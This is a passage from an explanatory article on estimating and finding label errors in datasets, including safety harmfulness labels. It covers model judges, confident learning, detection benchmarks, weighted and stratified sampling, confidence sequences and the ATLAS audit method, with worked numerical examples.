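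One of their examples shows how calibration can go wrong. A classifier had a true error rate of 41%, over the 30% limit. In a human-checked set of 25 comments, the judge caught every error but wrongly flagged 53% of the correct classifications. At those rates, the judge would flag 67% of the classifications made by a classifier at the limit. It flagged only 44.7% in the large set, so the classifier passed. The human labels alone gave an error rate of 32%, and a test based on them correctly withheld the certificate. The Rogan-Gladen correction would have given an error rate of −17%, which clearly showed that the estimated false positive rate was too high.

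### When a model judge saves human labels

Calibrating a judge takes human labels that people could have spent on a direct audit. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the two uses. They calculate how many human labels a direct audit needs for each one that a judge-assisted audit needs to reach the same precision, assuming that the judge can review unlimited items for free. If θ is the share of labels that are correct, s the share of correct labels that the judge accepts, and a the share of wrong labels that it accepts, the ratio is

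θ(1 − θ)(s − a)²/[θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a))]²

A judge reduces the number of human labels needed when the ratio is above 1. In the invented dataset, 10% of the harmful labels are wrong. A judge that catches 90% of the wrong labels and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones has a ratio of 1.27, so it reduces the human labels needed by about a fifth. A judge that catches the same share but wrongly flags 10% of the correct labels has a ratio of 0.64, so using it takes 56% more human labels than not using it.

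As a rough rule, when most labels are correct, a judge saves human work only if its false-positive rate (the share of correct labels it flags as wrong) is lower than the share of labels that are wrong. For the safe labels in the invented dataset, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.3%.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a model being judged. The ratio was above 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text test, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The highest ratio was 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but the ratio was only 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly,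 so a judge that accepted every answer would also be right about 80% of the time.

The cost of running the judge narrows the advantage further. In the best of the six pairs, using the judge saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, but in another pair a label had to cost more than $21.55. These estimates leave out the cost of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to calibrate the judge.

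The questions had exact answers, so harmfulness labels could give different results. Better judges would also help, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. Models may still help auditors choose which items people check. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 with 200 human labels, Choi and colleagues grouped its answers by its stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when they took equal numbers from each group.

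### When the human labels are wrong too

These methods for calibrating a judge treat human labels as the truth. If people make mistakes, the judge's measured accuracy is its agreement with those people. Choi and colleagues distinguish three cases.

If human error is negligible, the formulas work as they stand. If auditors can estimate the humans' sensitivity and specificity from adjudicated examples, they can correct the human labels first, as they would for any other imperfect auditor. This adds uncertainty that a larger audit sample won't remove. To correct the judge's measured accuracy as well, they have to assume that the judge and the humans make independent mistakes.

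In the third case, each item has one label from people of unknown reliability. Here no statistical method can determine the true rate, however many items there are. In the invented dataset, the labelers marked 2,400 of the 100,000 responses harmful, and every row of this table is consistent with that count:

| Harmful responses caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Truly harmful responses | Wrong labels |
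|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2,400 | 0 |
| 87.8% | 0.25% | 2,460 | 540 |
| 50% | 0% | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| 24% | 0% | 10,000 | 7,600 |
| None to catch | 2.4% | 0 | 2,400 |

Labeling another million responses in the same way would make the 2.4% more precise but would not show which row is true. Auditors can narrow the range only with outside information. For example, if they are confident that the labelers catch at least half of all harmful responses, the dataset contains at most 4,800 of them, though it could still contain none. To narrow the range much further, they need trusted verdicts on some responses or repeated labels from raters whose mistakes are independent.

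## Flagging likely mislabels with confident learning and related methods

Most items that auditors reread have correct labels, so developers also use software to search for the wrong ones. They usually train a model on the dataset and look for items where its prediction conflicts with the recorded label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) presented the best-known version, confident learning, and released it as a free Python package, cleanlab. Confident learning also estimates how many labels are wrong. The flags help developers find errors to fix, but an error rate based on them can be off by a factor of three or more.

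### A ten-item example

Confident learning starts from a prediction for each item by a model that wasn't trained on that item, since a model trained on the item might have memorized its label. Developers get these out-of-sample predictions by cross-validation. They divide the dataset into several equal parts (Northcutt and colleagues mostly used four), train a model on all but one part, use it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every item has a prediction.

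Suppose this produces the following probabilities for ten responses. D and J are mislabeled, and the other eight labels are correct.

| Response | Recorded label | Predicted probability of "harmful" | Counted as truly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 80% | Harmful |
| B | Harmful | 60% | Harmful |
| C | Harmful | 35% | Not counted |
| D | Harmful | 5% | Safe |
| E | Safe | 2% | Safe |
| F | Safe | 4% | Safe |
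| G | Safe | 6% | Safe |
| H | Safe | 10% | Safe |
| I | Safe | 20% | Not counted |
| J | Safe | 48% | Harmful |

The last column comes from comparing each probability with a threshold. The threshold for each class is the average probability of that class among the items with that label. For "harmful", this is the average of 80%, 60%, 35% and 5%, which is 45%. For "safe", it is the average probability of "safe" among the other six responses, which is 85%.

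The method counts a response as truly harmful if its probability of "harmful" is at least 45%, and as truly safe if its probability of "safe" is at least 85%. If a response passed both thresholds, the method would choose the label with the higher probability. C and I pass neither, so the method leaves them out. J counts as harmful even though the model gives "safe" a slightly higher probability. Models often give low probabilities to a class with few examples, and a fixed cutoff of 50% would have missed J.

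The method then puts the counts in a table:

| | Counted as truly harmful | Counted as truly safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeled harmful** | 2 | 1 |
| **Labeled safe** | 1 | 4 |

These counts cover only eight of the ten responses, so the method scales each row to match the number of responses with that recorded label. The first row becomes 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to four, and the second becomes 1.2 and 4.8, which add up to six. Dividing by ten gives the estimated joint distribution, the share of the dataset with each combination of recorded and true label. The two kinds of error make up 13.3% and 12% of the dataset, so the estimated error rate is about 25%, compared with a true rate of 20%. The scaling assumes that the responses left out are as likely to be mislabeled as the counted responses with the same recorded label.

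Finally, the method ranks the suspected mislabels. It can rank them by self-confidence, which is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, or by margin, which is self-confidence minus the probability of the most likely other label. With only two labels, both give the same order.

By default, Northcutt and colleagues flag the items in the two error cells, here D and J. Another option is to rank the whole dataset by self-confidence and flag the lowest-ranked items, as many as the estimated number of errors. The three lowest self-confidences are 5% for D, 35% for C and 52% for J, so a developer who flagged two items this way would choose D and C. C is a harmful response that was labeled correctly but was hard for the model to classify, while J, a harmful response labeled harmless, would not be flagged.

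### The assumption behind the method

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on an item's true class. This is reasonable for some purposes. For example, Northcutt and colleagues point out that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The assumption is less reasonable for harmfulness labels, because it implies that labelers are as likely to miss an explicit bomb recipe as a veiled threat.

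If this were true of the invented dataset, every truly harmful response would have had an 87.8% chance of a harmful label, and every truly safe one a 0.25% chance. A perfect model would predict exactly these probabilities. The thresholds would be 79% for "harmful" and 99.5% for "safe". All 300 missed harms would pass the first and all 240 false alarms would pass the second, so the method would find every error. Northcutt and colleagues prove a general version of this result, provided that the items that deserve a label are the most likely to receive it. The model's probabilities can be somewhat wrong, as long as each stays on the correct side of its threshold.

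The result changes if some harm is easier to miss. Suppose the labelers perform like the rater in the earlier gold-item example, who misses 1% of blatant harm and half of subtle harm, which makes up 20% of harmful responses. They would miss about 266 harmful responses, 246 of them subtle. A perfect model would give each subtle response a 50% chance of a harmful label. The threshold for "harmful" would be about 84%, so none of the 246 would pass it. Even with perfect predictions, confident learning would find only the 20 missed blatant responses and estimate a miss rate of about 1% instead of 10.8%.

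### Ten datasets and the 3.3% figure

Confident learning became widely known through Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's (2021) study of ten popular datasets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used it to flag suspect labels in images, text and audio, then paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check them. For two very large datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged labels.

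Five workers independently judged each flagged item. They saw the recorded label and the model's predicted label in random order, with examples of each, and chose one, both or neither. The study counted the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five said it applied. All the checking on Mechanical Turk cost $1,623.

| Dataset | Content | Share of items flagged | Share of checked flags confirmed | Errors confirmed, as a share of the dataset |
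|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.0% | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos | 2.8% | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos | 22.4% | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos | 7.9% | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photos | 10.9% | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 13.5% | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.2% | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 5.2% | 55% | 2.90% |
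| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 5.3% | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.5% | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and confirmed errors made up 3.3% of a dataset. Northcutt and colleagues called the 3.3% a lower bound because nobody had yet checked the items the software didn't flag.

The estimate is a lower bound only if every confirmed error is real, and the voting rule also counted unsettled cases as errors. IMDB is the most similar to a harmfulness dataset among the ten, since each label is either "positive" or "negative". The workers confirmed 725 errors in IMDB, but a majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of them. Counting only those 173 would lower IMDB's estimated error rate from 2.9% to 0.7%.

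The workers could also accept a wrong correction. One ImageNet photo was labeled "tick", and the model predicted "scorpion". The workers chose "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider.

### What the ImageNet experts found among the unflagged images

The same study then checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet labels, the most important step for estimating an error rate. The researchers randomly chose one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and one flagged image from each of the 934 categories that had any.

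The experts were the paper's three authors and an experienced data labeler. They didn't know which images the software had flagged. At least two of them judged each image independently, looking up unfamiliar categories. They agreed on 77% of the images and discussed the other 438 until they reached a consensus. They averaged 67 seconds per image, compared with about 5 for the Mechanical Turk workers.

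| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label correct | 548 | 840 |
| Other label correct | 165 | 32 |
| Both labels apply | 122 | 91 |
| Neither label applies | 99 | 37 |
| **Total** | 934 | 1,000 |

The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones, so a flagged label was 2.6 times as likely to be wrong. But unflagged images made up 89% of the dataset. If 16% of those 44,560 images were mislabeled, they contained about 7,130 errors, in addition to the 2,916 the workers had confirmed. Including these errors raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%. The sample included only 1,000 unflagged images, so the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

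Many of these errors are not clear mistakes. In 91 of the 160 unflagged cases, the recorded label was correct but another label also applied, and only 32 had a single clear correction. If we counted only clear corrections and used the experts' verdicts for both groups, the error rate would be about 5%. The software would still have missed about 60% of the clear errors and about three-quarters of the errors of any kind.

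The share of flagged labels is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate and can be too low or too high. The software flagged 10.9% of ImageNet, about half the estimated error rate. In MNIST, it flagged 1%, or 100 labels, but the workers confirmed only 15 of them as errors. To estimate the rate, auditors have to check both flagged and unflagged labels and weight each group by its size, as with any strata. For ImageNet, this gives 0.109 × 0.54 for the flagged images plus 0.891 × 0.16 for the rest, or about 0.20.

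The error rate among unflagged items is much harder to measure when errors are rare. Suppose the software flagged 600 of the safe labels in the invented dataset, including 120 of the 300 missed harms. The true error rate among safe labels would be about 0.3%, but the software would flag 0.61% of them, and the confirmed errors would make up only 0.12%. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged safe labels would contain only about two of the 180 remaining missed harms. Auditors can also use flags to choose which items to check, but they then have to correct the estimate for that selection.

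### How many errors the flags miss

In 2019, Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on errors they had planted by randomly changing 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The default method found 84–91% of the errors, and 67–78% of its flags were correct, but the planted errors exactly fit the method's assumption that error rates depend only on the class.

Human labeling mistakes are harder to find than random ones, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), which compares many ways of ranking suspect labels. In its main test, a reviewer starts with the most suspect label, checks as many labels as there are errors in the dataset, and corrects every error found. The score is the share of errors that remain. With half the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, the best all-round method left 6% of the errors. With a set of human labels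 for the same images, about 40% of them wrong, it left 13%.

That method averages the model's probabilities over the whole training run, then compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels. Models tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels, so the early predictions can still reveal an error. The method doesn't use cross-validation.

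The table compares confident learning with two other methods on datasets with real labeling errors. "Simple disagreement" uses no class thresholds and flags every item where the cross-validated model's top prediction differs from the recorded label.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Errors left by confident learning | Errors left by simple disagreement | Errors left by averaging over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
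| CIFAR-10, better human labels | 9% | 52% | 30% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, worse human labels | 40% | 28% | 17% | 13% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 42% | 33% | 28% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 66% | 44% | 35% |

The test may be unfair to confident learning, which determines how many items to flag instead of ranking every item. Pickler and colleagues therefore also ran the test with confident learning setting the number of items to check. The averaging method still left fewer errors on all four datasets, although the difference on Clothing1M was only 2 percentage points.

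For most methods, cross-validation gave no consistent benefit, perhaps because each model trains on less data. It helped confident learning on these four datasets, though. Without cross-validation, the share of errors left in the better CIFAR-10 labels rose from 52% to 80%. The benchmark covered only images and tabular data, so the figures may not hold for text.

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, found that confident learning can make few false accusations but miss most of the errors. They changed 5% of the labels in several sets of medical images at random, then ran the cleanlab software with its default settings. These are the results for chest X-rays labeled for pneumonia:

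| Model | Planted errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, pretrained on other images | 42.3% | 94.2% |
| ResNet, pretrained on other images | 16.5% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet, trained from scratch | 67.1% | 95.8% |
| ResNet, trained from scratch | 70.4% | 90.7% |

With the pretrained ResNet, a developer who counted only the correct flags would estimate the error rate at 0.8% when it was actually 5%. The pretrained models did worse on other datasets. They found only 12–14% of the errors in retina images, and most of their flags were wrong. They found none of the errors in a breast-imaging dataset with 546 training examples.

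With the same pretrained models, the researchers' own method, ALED, found 80–85% of the errors in the chest X-rays, and 79–84% of its flags were correct. ALED looks for items whose internal representations in the model resemble those of the other class. The comparison was small, with three runs per result, and ALED's developers conducted it themselves. The paper doesn't describe any cross-validation. If there was none, the models may have memorized some of the wrong labels, which would help explain why confident learning found so few.

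Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the errors that confident learning missed mainly to its strict cutoff. It often ranked suspect labels about as well as ALED did, but it stopped flagging too early. A reviewer with time could therefore find more errors by reading further down the ranking. Other methods need no classifier. For example, one method for safety data compares each item's label with those of the most similar items.

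### Suspicion falls on the rarer label

Models are often less confident about the rarer class, so its labels look more suspicious even when they are correct. C ranked above J in the ten-item example for this reason. In a safety dataset, the rarer label is usually "harmful", so reviewers would recheck many correct "harmful" labels before reaching the harmful items mislabeled as harmless.

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested calibration as a remedy. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the items it rates 70% likely to be harmful are harmful. The researchers used a separate set of labeled items to adjust the models' probabilities before ranking the suspected mislabels. They tested four detection methods, including one based on confident learning, on 19 text and tabular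 datasets in which 3% to 50% of the labels were wrong.

The methods removed items from rarer classes disproportionately often until they were calibrated, after which they removed items from rarer classes at about the same rate as others. Calibration started to help with a few dozen items, and the benefit leveled off in the hundreds. When the calibration items contained errors like those in the training data, calibration did not improve the results or make them significantly worse.

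One of their examples, a set of text messages labeled by simple keyword rules, resembles the search for missed harms. About 90% of the messages were legitimate and the rest were spam. Before calibration, the five most suspect messages were all labeled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the two most suspect were phone advertisements that the rules had labeled legitimate.

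Chibane and colleagues tested calibration by removing the suspected mislabels, training a new classifier on the remaining items, and measuring its performance on a clean test set. Calibration significantly improved that performance for all four methods. An earlier correction, which shifts the probabilities by each class's average, made little difference. The study didn't measure how many more errors calibration found.

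### When the model learns the mistake

Calibration can't help if the labelers made the same mistake so often that the model learned it. Suppose 100 responses give dangerous instructions and end with a safety warning, and because of the warning, the labelers marked 90 of them safe and only 10 harmful. A model trained on these labels learns that such responses have a 10% chance of being labeled harmful. It gives the 90 wrong labels a self-confidence of 90%, so they are unlikely to be flagged. The 10 correct labels get a self-confidence of 10%, which puts them among the first to be flagged. A developer who deleted the flagged examples without reading them would remove the only correctly labeled examples of this kind.

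Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem. It keeps a model from memorizing the label of the item it is scoring, but the rest of the dataset contains the same mistake.

Pickler and colleagues found 1,185 wrong labels and only 149 correct ones in one category of Clothing1M. Most of the detection methods did no better there than picking items at random.

A more powerful model may learn labelers' mistakes more thoroughly. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 image models on the 1,428 ImageNet photos for which most workers had chosen the same correction. NASNet-large matched the original wrong labels most often, on 19.6% of the photos, and gave the corrected label on 66.3%. The much smaller ResNet-18 gave the wrong label on 6.5% and the corrected one on 82.4%. The models had not trained on these photos, so they couldn't have memorized the individual errors. The comparison may favor ResNet-18,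 though, because a similar model had proposed the corrections.

Confident learning can fail on very rare harms, even if labelers usually recognize them. If a dataset contains only ten examples of a harm, each model in five-fold cross-validation trains on about eight of them, which may be too few to learn what they have in common. The models may then give all ten a low probability of being harmful. In that case, the method could flag the correctly labeled examples as mislabeled and overlook the ones that labelers wrongly marked as safe.

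A language model that judges responses against the written policy doesn't learn from the dataset's labels, so it can flag a mistake that every labeler made. But it may miss some kinds of mistakes. For example, if it also treats a safety warning as proof that a response is safe, it will approve the same 90 labels.

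## Directing checks to suspect items without biasing the estimate

Once software has flagged suspicious labels, auditors can check those first. They will find more errors per hour than by checking labels at random, but the error rate among the labels they check will be far higher than in the whole dataset. To estimate the dataset's error rate as well, they have to leave part of the selection to chance and weight each result by the inverse of the probability that they would check that item.

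### Finding errors and counting them

Even a mediocre suspicion score can save a lot of correction work. In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), then working at Apple, studied 42,611 ratings of search results for music, video and apps. The 751 annotators had rated how well each result matched the search, on a five-step scale from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". Experts who had helped develop the rating guidelines had checked every rating. The researchers trained a model to predict which ratings were wrong, using clues such as the annotator's past errors and the time spent on the task.

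For music searches, the model gave a wrong rating a higher suspicion score than a correct one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 10% of the ratings were wrong overall, but checking one of the 100 most suspicious music ratings was over four times as likely to catch an error as a random check. Catching 80% of the errors took about 3,000 checks instead of 5,000.

A developer who estimated the error rate from those first 100 ratings would report more than 40% instead of 10%. Peters and colleagues warn about this bias and leave the correction to future research. No formula can correct an estimate from a sample of only the most suspicious items, because the sample contains no evidence about the rest. Such a sample is fine for fixing errors, but estimating how many there are requires a sample in which every item had a chance of being included.

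The same thing happens in the invented dataset from the earlier example. Software flagged 600 of the 97,600 safe labels, and 120 of the 600 were missed harms. The other 97,000 included 180 more. Suppose the auditors can make 1,270 checks. If they read all 600 flagged responses and 670 of the others, they will find about 121 missed harms, or 9.5% of what they read. The true rate is 0.31%, so a random sample of the same size would contain about four.

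### Weighting each result by its chance of selection

To avoid this bias, auditors can give every item a known chance of selection above zero, then count each error they find as 1 divided by that chance. With N items in the dataset and a selection chance πᵢ for item i, the estimate is

Error rate = (1/N) × (sum of 1/πᵢ over the errors found)

This is inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. An error with a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 if the auditors select it and as 0 if they don't, so it counts as 1 on average over repeated audits.

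Suppose the auditors read a random half of the flagged responses (300) and a random hundredth of the others (970). They find 60 missed harms in the first group and two in the second, about as many as the true rates predict. The estimate is

60 × 2 + 2 × 100 = 320 missed harms

320/97,600 = 0.33%

Without the weights, the error rate would be 62/1,270, or 4.9%, sixteen times the true rate.

When all the items in a stratum have the same chance of selection, this is equivalent to weighting each stratum by its size. But auditors can give each item its own chance, based on a suspicion score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day at Pinterest to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of selection depends on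 its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. Compared with sampling by views alone, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate in a simulation, the intervals became up to 63% wider, but the estimates stayed essentially unbiased. Relying too heavily on the score widened the intervals more. Using the score to set each item's chance of being sampled narrowed the interval by about 46%, but using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. With the fourth power, low-scoring items rarely enter the sample, and when one turns out to be a violation, its very large weight distorts the estimate.

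The weights also magnify the auditors' own mistakes. Wrongly marking one of the 970 unflagged responses as harmful adds 100 missed harms to an estimate that should be about 300. So it is worth having an expert confirm every error found among items with large weights.

### Dividing the checks between strata

Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of checks between strata so that the estimate has the smallest possible variance. The number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to its size times its spread:

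nₕ ∝ Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

Here Nₕ is the number of items in the stratum and pₕ is its error rate. The spread, √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), is largest when half the labels are wrong. It is zero when all are right or all are wrong, in which case a single check would be enough.

Size times spread is 600 × 0.40 = 240 for the flagged responses and 97,000 × 0.043, or about 4,175, for the others. The flagged responses should therefore get only about 5% of the checks, even though they contain 40% of the missed harms. The table compares four ways to allocate 1,270 checks. The margins of error use the normal approximation, which is rough for such small counts but good enough to compare the plans.

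| Plan | Flagged responses read | Others read | Missed harms found, on average | Margin on the total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 8 | about 1,262 | 4 | ±295 |
| Every flagged response first | 600 | 670 | 121 | ±315 |
| Half of the flagged, a hundredth of the others | 300 | 970 | 62 | ±262 |
| Neyman allocation | 69 | 1,201 | 16 | ±241 |

Reading every flagged response finds by far the most errors but gives the least precise estimate, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses and this plan leaves the fewest checks for them. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, but its margin of error is only 18% narrower than that of a plain random sample. Unflagged items limit precision even more when harms are rarer. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social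 Networks* that when violations made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 items on Facebook, even carefully chosen samples often contained none.

Auditors don't know the error rates in advance, so they have to estimate the spread from a small pilot sample in each stratum. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this on about 1.7 million online comments with known toxicity labels. They built a simple keyword filter that caught only a third of the toxic comments, then estimated the share of toxic comments among those it let through, which was 4.1%. They used a language model's toxicity scores to divide these comments into strata. The best design needed up to half as many labels as random sampling to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value. A poor model would reduce this advantage but wouldn't bias the estimate.

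If a pilot finds no errors in a stratum, the stratum's estimated spread is zero, and the formula would assign it no more checks. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each pilot. With the same adjustment in a label audit, a stratum whose pilot contained 50 labels, all correct, would have an estimated error rate of 1/52, or 1.9%, and would keep receiving checks.

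Strata that look clean need these checks because they can contain most of the errors, as the unflagged responses do here. If the software has learned the labelers' mistakes, it will not flag them, and they will end up in these strata too. Auditors who read only the flagged responses would count 120 missed harms whether the unflagged responses contained 180 more or 18,000.

### Stopping when the number looks good

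Auditors who watch the estimate as they work may want to stop once the interval is narrow enough or the error rate looks low enough. Stopping this way invalidates an ordinary 95% interval, which has 95% coverage only if the auditors fix the sample size in advance. Each extra look is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. The usual margin of error also shrinks when few errors have turned up, so auditors who wait for a narrow interval are most likely to stop when the sample happens to understate the error rate.

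Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero and ran a standard test after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. A single test should give a false positive 5% of the time, but about 35% of the simulations produced at least one. With a method designed for repeated testing, fewer than 5% did.

That method produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all likely to be right at once. If Cₜ is the interval after t checks, then

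P(the true rate is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 95%

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, developed confidence sequences for fixed datasets. With these sequences, the auditors can look at the interval after every check and stop for any reason. The sequences require no assumptions about how the errors arose, since the only randomness is the order in which the auditors check the items. If the auditors check everything, the interval shrinks to the exact rate.

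One way to build a confidence sequence is with imaginary bets. To test whether the error rate could be 10%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that it is lower. Each correct label multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each wrong label multiplies it by 0.1. If the rate really is 10%, the bet is fair:

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

A gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the gambler reaches $20, the auditors can rule out an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence. This would take 32 correct labels in a row, compared with 29 for a test with a fixed sample size. To get an interval, the auditors run the same test for every possible error rate and add a second gambler, who bets that the true rate is higher than the one being tested. The interval contains the rates that neither gambler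 rules out. Because there are two gamblers, each has to reach $40 to rule out a rate.

Confidence sequences let an audit stop at any time, but they are wider than ordinary intervals. When Molitor and colleagues reanalyzed a survey of 18,021 people about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while confidence sequences excluded it for 20.

### How ATLAS chooses and weights each check

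In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) combine directed checks with a confidence sequence in a method called ATLAS. They designed it for programs that pay landowners to protect wildlife. The payments depend on which species appear in sensor records such as camera-trap photos, so wrong labels cost money, but experts can't check every record.

ATLAS repeats four steps:

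1. **Predict the error rate in each stratum.** In the wildlife test, the strata were the 46 recorded labels. Every prediction starts at 50% and changes as the experts check records.
2. **Choose a stratum at random.** With 30% weight, its chance depends on how many unchecked records it has. With the other 70%, it depends on that number times the predicted spread, as in Neyman allocation.
3. **Have an expert check a random record from that stratum,** then use the result to compute a new estimate of the overall error rate.
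4. **Update the confidence sequence,** and stop once it is narrow enough.

The estimate in the third step is

Z = θ̂ + [M/(N × π)] × (d − ê)

Here θ̂ is the predicted error rate for the whole dataset, N is the number of records in the dataset, M is the number of unchecked records in the chosen stratum, π is the chance of choosing that stratum, and ê is the stratum's predicted error rate. The check result d is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right.

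For example, suppose ATLAS predicts an overall error rate of 15%. One stratum contains half the records, has a predicted error rate of 10%, and has a 25% chance of selection. If the expert finds a wrong label there, Z is 0.15 + 2 × 0.9 = 195%. If the label is right, Z is 0.15 − 2 × 0.1 = −5%. Neither is a sensible error rate, but the average is correct even if the prediction is wrong. Suppose 20% of the labels in this stratum are actually wrong, while the other predictions are right. The true overall rate is then 20%. Z averages 35% when ATLAS chooses this stratum and 15% when it chooses any other, so its overall average is

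0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%

Bad predictions therefore make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The confidence sequence remains valid as long as ATLAS sets its predictions, selection chances and bets before each result comes in.

### Results on 33,403 wildlife records

Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on 33,403 camera-trap records from Kenya that experts had already corrected, so they could replay the audit 100 times and compare each result with the truth. They also used three public datasets, CIFAR-10N (small photos), ReImageNet (photos) and CleanCoNLL (words in news articles, labeled as names or not). The table shows how many checks each method needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The figures for the first three methods are medians. The error rates for the Kenyan records and CIFAR-10N are calculated from the Wald sample sizes.

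| | Kenyan wildlife | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong labels** | about 18% | about 17% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| **ATLAS, directed checks** | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| **ATLAS, random checks** | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| **Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's confidence sequence** | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
| **Serfling's bound, fixed sample** | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |
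| **Wald interval, fixed sample** | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

On the wildlife records, ATLAS needed 603 checks, about a seventh as many as the earlier confidence sequence or Serfling's bound, which is valid for any dataset but requires a fixed sample size. With random checks, ATLAS needed 814, so its way of computing the interval accounts for about 94% of the reduction from 4,021 to 603. Directing checks to suspect items reduced the number by a further 26% on the wildlife records, but by only 4% on CleanCoNLL.

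The Wald interval, which uses the ordinary normal approximation, needed fewer checks than ATLAS on two of the datasets. However, its sample sizes are calculated as if the auditors already knew the true variance, and it doesn't allow them to stop early.

Choosing records only because they look suspicious did much worse. One version of the method in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) selects records with probability proportional to their predicted chance of being wrong. On the wildlife records, it usually failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks, even though it corrects for the unequal selection probabilities.

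The reduction in checks depends on reasonable predictions. ATLAS needed 603 to 631 checks when it started by assuming that anywhere from 20% to 80% of the labels were correct, but 2,352 when it started by assuming that all of them were. Random checks needed fewer than that with the same starting assumption. Strongly overconfident predictions made directed checks 43% slower than random ones. In the main test, the confidence sequence contained the true rate after every check in 94 of the 100 audits, close to the nominal 95.5%.

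ATLAS can also weight some errors more heavily than others. Mistaking cattle for a lion inflates a landowner's diversity score far more than confusing two common species does. Correcting the labels lowered the score from 8.16 to 4.94. ATLAS needed 1,625 directed checks to estimate diversity to within 5%, compared with 2,550 random checks.

### What carries over to harmfulness labels

Lin and colleagues mention content moderation as a possible use but don't test it. The statistical guarantee applies there too, because it requires only a fixed dataset, random selection with known probabilities, and correct expert verdicts. A developer could also use the weights to reflect severity, for example by counting a missed weapons recipe as 1 and a missed insult as 0.1.

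The assumption that the experts' verdicts are correct is much harder to meet for harmfulness than for animals in photos. A confidence sequence doesn't account for the experts' mistakes, so auditors would have to correct for those separately.

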